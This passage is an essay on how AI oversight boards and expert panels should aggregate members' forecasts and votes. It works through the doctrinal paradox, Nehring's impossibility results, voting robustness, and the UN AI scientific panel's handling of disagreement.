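Even a careful question controls only for the facts it specifies. If Nadia says what she would want after a clean review, her fears about the river no longer affect her answer, but her dislike of the noise still depends on how loud she expects the data center to be. Omar's enthusiasm depends on how many jobs he expects. A developer could also ask about noise and jobs, but could not ask about every factual belief that affects their answers.

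Deliberation may be the easiest place to start asking about factual beliefs. Participants in the Habermas Machine study already wrote a paragraph that usually explained their position, and each question took about 15 minutes. Asking them to add what they expected to happen, and what they would want if they were wrong, would not take much longer. But it might lower endorsement, because people may withdraw their support when they learn they have been agreeing to a bet on what will happen. Developers who measure success by endorsement therefore have little incentive to ask.

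## How should an oversight body treat a unanimous vote?

An oversight body should find out what its members expect before it relies on a unanimous vote, but it shouldn't discard the vote just because their reasons differ. Members can disagree about every relevant fact and still be right to act together. If the body instead votes on each of their reasons separately, it can do the opposite of what they all recommend.

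### Three members and three dangers

Suppose a three-member board must pause a new AI model if the model could help build a biological weapon, carry out major cyberattacks or escape its developer's control. Each member thinks a different one of these dangers is present.

| | Biological | Cyber | Loss of control | At least one danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.92 |
| Member B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.92 |
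| Member C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.92 |
| Average | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.92 |

The members treat the dangers as independent, so each puts the chance that the model is safe at 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 8 percent. All three vote to pause. But if they vote on each danger separately, they reject each one by two votes to one, and the board has no grounds for a pause.

The conflict is milder if members give probabilities instead of yes-or-no votes. If the board averages the members' full forecasts, the chance of at least one danger stays at 92 percent. If it averages the forecasts for each danger separately and assumes the dangers are independent, the chance falls to 1 − 0.63³, or about 75 percent. The board would then give the model a 25 percent chance of being safe, about three times what any member believes.

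Acting on the unanimous vote looks sound here because the members want the same thing and each would still vote to pause if they adopted either colleague's forecast. The decision therefore passes the all-beliefs test, which the trigger clause fails. Even a 75 percent chance of danger justifies a pause if missing a danger is at least as bad as pausing needlessly.

### How a vote on reasons can overturn the conclusion

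Lawyers call a closely related problem the doctrinal paradox. Suppose a defendant owes damages only if he had a duty to take care and was negligent. Of three judges, one accepts both premises, one accepts only the duty, and one accepts only the negligence. Each premise has the support of two judges, but two judges also think the defendant owes nothing.

Kopecky and Betz (2024), in *Inconsistent belief aggregation in diverse and polarised groups*, explain why an expert panel can run into problems whether it votes on the conclusion or on the premises. If the experts vote only on the conclusion, they may have no reasons that a majority supports when someone later asks for them. If they vote only on the premises, they may announce a conclusion that most of them reject. The board would face the first problem as soon as the developer asked which danger to fix.

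Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, studied cases in which a vote on premises overturns a unanimous conclusion. In his court example, the plaintiff must also show that the negligence caused the damage, and each of three judges rejects a different one of the three premises. All three judges think the defendant owes nothing, but a majority accepts each premise, so a court that votes on premises awards damages. The board's case is the reverse, since a majority rejects each of the three dangers even though the board's vote is unanimous.

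The board can solve its problem by changing the number of votes needed to find that a danger is present. Suppose it requires at least a third of the members. If every member sees at least one of three dangers, at least one danger must reach that threshold, so a unanimous vote for a pause is upheld. But on a three-member board, this rule also lets one member impose a pause that the other two oppose.

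For some other rules, no such adjustment works. Suppose the board must pause any model that shows at least two of four warning signs. All three members see the first sign, and each also sees a different second sign, so they all want to pause. If a sign needs two or three votes to count, only the first one does, and the board doesn't pause. If one vote is enough, the board can make the opposite mistake. When each member sees just one sign, different from the others', nobody wants to pause, but the board counts three signs and pauses anyway.

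Setting different thresholds for different signs doesn't help, because the thresholds must average at most one-third of the members to respect every unanimous vote for a pause, and at least half to respect every unanimous vote against a pause. Nehring proves a general version of this result for decisions that depend on at least five premises, none of which is necessary or sufficient by itself. If accepting another premise never turns a yes into a no, any method that settles the premises one at a time will sometimes overturn a unanimous conclusion, unless a single member decides everything.

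Mixed rules can give one member surprising power. Suppose the board must pause a model that has a catastrophic capability or shows at least two of three lesser signs. Member A sees the first and second signs, B sees the first and third, and C sees only the catastrophic capability, so all three vote to pause. If the lesser signs need a majority, only the first passes. To respect the unanimous vote, the board would have to accept that the model has the catastrophic capability, even though only C sees it.

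Assigning questions to specialists creates the same conflict. In an example that Nehring credits to Dietrich and List, a conclusion depends on two premises, and a different person decides each one. Suppose the board pauses a model if and only if it has a dangerous capability and its safeguards fail. The capability expert finds that the model has the capability but trusts the safeguards. The safeguards expert finds that the safeguards fail but doubts that the model has the capability. Both vote against a pause, yet their findings together require one. The findings may deserve more trust than the votes in this case, since each expert's vote relied on a guess about the other's subject.

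A board could avoid the conflict by considering the premises and the conclusion together and dropping whichever majority finding has the least support. Nehring shows the drawback of this with an example of a seven-judge court. When two judges change their minds about whether the defendant had a duty, the court's finding on negligence flips, even though no judge has changed their mind about negligence. A developer that received such a ruling could fairly complain that the board had chosen its findings to fit its decision.

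### What separate averages leave out

A board that handles each question separately can still go wrong when its members answer with probabilities. Suppose a model is dangerous if, in at least one of three areas, it has a harmful capability and its safeguards fail. The board then has two questions for each area, or six in total. Each member answers 0.9 to two of them and 0.1 to the other four, and treats all six as independent. The table shows which questions each member answered with 0.9 on two different boards.

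| | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| Member A | Biological capability, biological safeguards fail | Biological capability, cyber safeguards fail |
| Member B | Cyber capability, cyber safeguards fail | Cyber capability, control safeguards fail |
| Member C | Control capability, control safeguards fail | Control capability, biological safeguards fail |
| Each member's chance of danger | 81% | 18% |

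On both boards, each question gets one answer of 0.9 and two of 0.1. Any method that combines the answers question by question and treats the members alike therefore gives the same result for both boards. But if the threshold for a pause is 50 percent, everyone on the first board wants a pause and everyone on the second opposes one. The example uses a pattern from Nehring's proof that no such method can respect unanimity in every case.

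An official who saw only the six averages could not tell these two boards apart, so a board should ask each member for an overall forecast as well as answers to the separate questions.

### Investors and trustees

Nehring does not think a group should always follow its members' unanimous conclusion. He describes two investors who would share the profit from a project equally. The project returns ten times its cost if two independent conditions hold, and nothing otherwise. The first investor gives the conditions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Each puts the chance of success at 9 percent, just below the 10 percent needed to break even. But if they average their forecasts for each condition, the chance becomes 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent, which makes the project look well worth funding.

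Nehring thinks the case for letting the investors refuse is strong. They are risking their own money, and people arguably have a right to make their own mistakes. Their disagreement also doesn't prove that either is irrational, since they may have started from different beliefs.

Nehring reaches a different conclusion if the two are trustees investing for a child. Their preferences no longer matter for their own sake, and their forecasts are only information for deciding on the child's behalf. They may then be right to invest on the basis of the 25 percent figure. He accepts the odd consequence that a sole trustee with either forecast should refuse to invest, while the two together should invest.

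Members of an AI oversight body are more like trustees than investors, because most of the consequences fall on the public. Their unanimity therefore has little authority of its own, and the reason to follow it has to be what they know. But this doesn't show that the body should average question by question. Nehring argues that if the evidence on each condition is independent, it shouldn't matter which member holds which combination of views. Averaging the full forecasts would keep the trustees' estimate at 9 percent, and would make more sense if one of them probably understands the project better overall.

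Some boards have members who represent companies or campaign groups and have a stake in the result. Nehring leaves open how to treat groups that combine self-interest with responsibility for others.

### Agreeing on a voting rule for the wrong reasons

Members can also agree unanimously on a voting rule because each side expects to win under it. An oversight body could adopt its rules for this reason, as the voters in *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* do when they all support a two-thirds rule for an amendment. Suppose a nine-member board agrees that a pause will need six votes. The cautious members expect most pauses to get at least six, and the others expect them to get three at most. If five members turn out to favor most pauses, the cautious side will keep losing under a rule it supported, even though it has a majority.

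The paper proposes a minimum standard for such rules. The board forecasts how often its decisions will match each member's own vote. A voting rule is robust if, under every forecast in a chosen set, at least one member gets their way more than half the time. Otherwise, there is a forecast under which every member would do at least as well with an inverse rule that always produces the opposite decision.

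The set could contain every weighted average of the members' forecasts, as in the belief-neutral criterion. The paper proves that a rule is robust if and only if there are fixed, non-negative weights for the members that make their weighted average success rate higher than one-half under every forecast in the set.

For the nine-member board, the six-vote rule does worst when exactly five members want a pause, because the board then does nothing and only four members get their way. With any other split, at least five get their way. If the members can't predict who will be on which side, the rule is robust as long as every forecast in the set puts the chance of a five-to-four vote for a pause below one half.

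No supermajority rule is robust under every possible forecast. With an odd number of members, simple majority voting is the only rule that is robust in this sense and treats all members alike. With an even number, no rule meets both conditions, though giving the chair a casting vote makes majority voting robust.

The paper uses the same forecast to judge every member's success rate, because using each member's own forecast would rule out everything except dictatorship. Anyone who doesn't control every decision might be certain that the next one will go against them, and if all members believed this, none would expect to get their way.

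The standard helps expose a rule that members support only because they disagree about who will win. It can't determine how many votes a pause should need, because it treats a needless pause and a missed danger as equally bad. If missing a danger is four times as bad as pausing needlessly, the board should pause whenever the chance of danger is above 20 percent. It might then sensibly require fewer votes for a pause than for approval.

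### Checking a unanimous vote

Before discussing a case, the board should ask each member to write down a forecast for every disputed fact, an overall forecast, and the evidence for each. The reasons matter even when the forecasts match. Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues point out in *Dimensions of Disagreement* (2024) that Earth-centered and Sun-centered models made very similar predictions about where the planets would appear in the sky. Two board members could likewise both put the chance of a cyber danger at 0.9, one because of the AI model's own abilities and the other because of a tool the developer has given it. If the developer removed the tool, their forecasts would no longer match.

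After the vote, the chair can apply the all-beliefs test by asking each member whether they would still support the decision under every other member's forecast. If any member says no, that is a reason to look more closely, but it needn't block the decision, since people can have good reasons to support a policy that fails this demanding test.

The board could then apply the weaker No-Betting Pareto test. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a regulator using it for large financial deals. The parties would describe the possible states of the world, what each owns and what would change hands, and produce a single belief under which none of them loses. The regulator would specify in advance how cautious each kind of institution should be, so that a pension fund could not claim a hedge fund's tolerance for risk. Gilboa and colleagues compare this to the analysis companies already provide when seeking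 approval for a merger.

They find the case for such a check especially strong when institutions manage other people's money. An AI oversight board is similar because it takes risks on the public's behalf. Before considering any model, the board could decide how bad a missed danger is relative to a needless pause, then ask members for a shared forecast that fits that judgment. For the three-danger board, any member's forecast would meet this requirement.

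The members should also pool their evidence, because a forecast alone doesn't show how much its author knows. Suppose all three members began by giving each danger a 10 percent chance, and each then tested for a different danger and raised that forecast to 90 percent. The other two haven't seen the evidence from that test, so their forecasts for that danger are still the 10 percent they started with. Once the members pool their evidence, they should give each danger a 90 percent chance and put the chance of at least one at 99.9 percent.

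Now suppose the members began by giving each danger a 50 percent chance, and each ran independent tests for all three. For each danger, one member's result multiplied the odds by nine, and the other two members' results each divided them by nine. The combined odds of each danger are 1 to 9, or a 10 percent chance, and the chance of at least one is 27 percent. As with the two evaluators who wrongly voted against a halt, the unanimous vote could be a mistake. A 27 percent chance would justify a pause only if missing a danger were at least about three times as bad as pausing needlessly.

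Oktar and colleagues explain that the same testimony can push two people apart if one thinks the source is usually right and the other thinks it is usually wrong. Suppose two board members each think there is a 50 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and its developer then publishes a reassuring report. One member thinks developers publish such reports for 80 percent of safe models and 20 percent of dangerous ones, so her estimate falls to 20 percent. The other thinks they do so for 40 percent of safe models and 80 percent of dangerous ones, because developers with something to hide try harder to reassure people, so his estimate rises to 67 percent. More reports like this from the same developer would divide them further, so the board should look for a test that both members trust.

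Finally, the board should set a date or an event for a review. If a test rules out the biological danger, member A's estimate of the chance of at least one danger falls from 92 to 19 percent, but B's and C's fall only to 91 percent. The members could then immediately disagree about the pause. The board can avoid a dispute by deciding at the start whether the pause will last until tests have ruled out all three dangers or members will vote again after each result.

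Many of these steps are part of structured expert elicitation, in which a facilitator collects experts' forecasts privately, lets them compare reasons, and asks again before combining the answers. United Nations University (2025) dates formal mechanisms for establishing scientific consensus to the late 1950s and 1960s.

Kopecky and Betz's simulations suggest that panels whose members hold many different views most need something better than a quick vote. They generated networks of related arguments, created groups with different mixtures of opinion, and had each group vote on every statement separately. Every simulated expert held consistent views, but some groups' combined views were contradictory. This happened mostly in the groups with many different views, and not in highly polarized ones. One likely reason is that when a group has two tightly knit camps, the larger one wins every vote,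 so the result is that camp's consistent view. More evidence did not reliably prevent contradictions when it still allowed several reasonable positions. The simulations measured only consistency, and a group with consistent conclusions can still be wrong.

### What the checks cost

The most obvious drawback of examining members' reasons for a unanimous vote is delay. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body, describes a dilemma in which policymakers must either act on weak evidence or wait until it may be too late. A board can reduce the harm from delay by imposing a short pause as soon as its members agree and examining their reasons during it. It should be more careful about approving the release of a model that anyone can download, because developers can't withdraw such a model afterwards, as the panel points out.

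Members may also misreport their forecasts. Suppose the three-danger board averages danger by danger and pauses only if the result is above 80 percent. Honest forecasts give 75 percent, so the board doesn't pause. If member A claims to be certain of all three dangers, the result rises to 93 percent and the board pauses. Gilboa and colleagues mention this kind of manipulation as a reason to prefer tests that don't rely on stated beliefs. Their own test relies on stated values instead, so it helps to fix those in advance. The board could also publish each member's record once the facts are known, though this may not deter someone who cares more about the current decision than about their reputation.

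Questioning members about their beliefs may undo some useful agreements. Members with opposed moral or religious views can often support the same rule as long as nobody asks them to defend those views, and a board gains little by asking. It can protect such agreements by asking only about disputed facts that could change the decision. Even factual findings can cause trouble, because they may set precedents. A member who would vote for a pause might oppose a formal finding that the model poses no biological danger, for fear that the developer would cite it next time. The board could record each member's forecasts without adopting an official finding on each danger.

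Not every lost agreement is harmful. If the safety group and the industry group compared forecasts and then withdrew from the trigger clause, at least one of them would have avoided a deal it should have expected to lose from.

### How the UN's scientific panel records disagreement

The UN panel has 40 members and a mandate to document both consensus and disagreement among scientists. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, it can't set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. It therefore can't pause a model, but a body with that power might rely on its reports.

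The panel's first report, published in July 2026, represents a "broad consensus", and the panel does not expect any member to endorse every point. This wording could describe very different levels of agreement. If each of the 40 members rejected a different point, every point would have at least 39 supporters, but nobody would endorse the whole report. Readers can't tell from the disclaimer which members disagree with which points.

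The report is more informative about why forecasts differ. It attributes conflicting forecasts of AI's effect on the economy to different assumptions about how quickly people will adopt AI and how many new tasks it will create. It also concludes that research does not yet clearly show how AI affects jobs, and that scientists still poorly understand how much AI increases the risk of deliberately created pandemics. A regulator can use these explanations to decide which facts to investigate. But the list of evidence gaps doesn't include individual members' probabilities, so a regulator can't use it to check whether the experts would still agree if their forecasts changed.

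An outside proposal for the panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), would have recorded dissent more directly by providing for notes of dissenting opinions. It also suggested an advisory council that could amend a report by a two-thirds vote on each amendment. The council would try to approve the final text by consensus but could approve it by a two-thirds majority, which the proposal acknowledged might differ from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's practice.

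Dissenting notes would show a regulator which findings were in dispute, and perhaps why. Voting on amendments separately could cause the problem Nehring describes, because three amendments could each win exactly two-thirds of the votes while every council member opposed one of them. The vote on the final text would let members reject a combination none of them wanted.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has considerable freedom to decide what it records. Governments wanted the UN to provide administrative support but not to drive the panel's working procedures or the content of its reports, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The panel's next annual report will inform a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the web page for its *Preliminary Report*. Before drafting that report, the panel could ask all 40 members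 for private forecasts on a few of the evidence gaps and publish the spread of answers without names.
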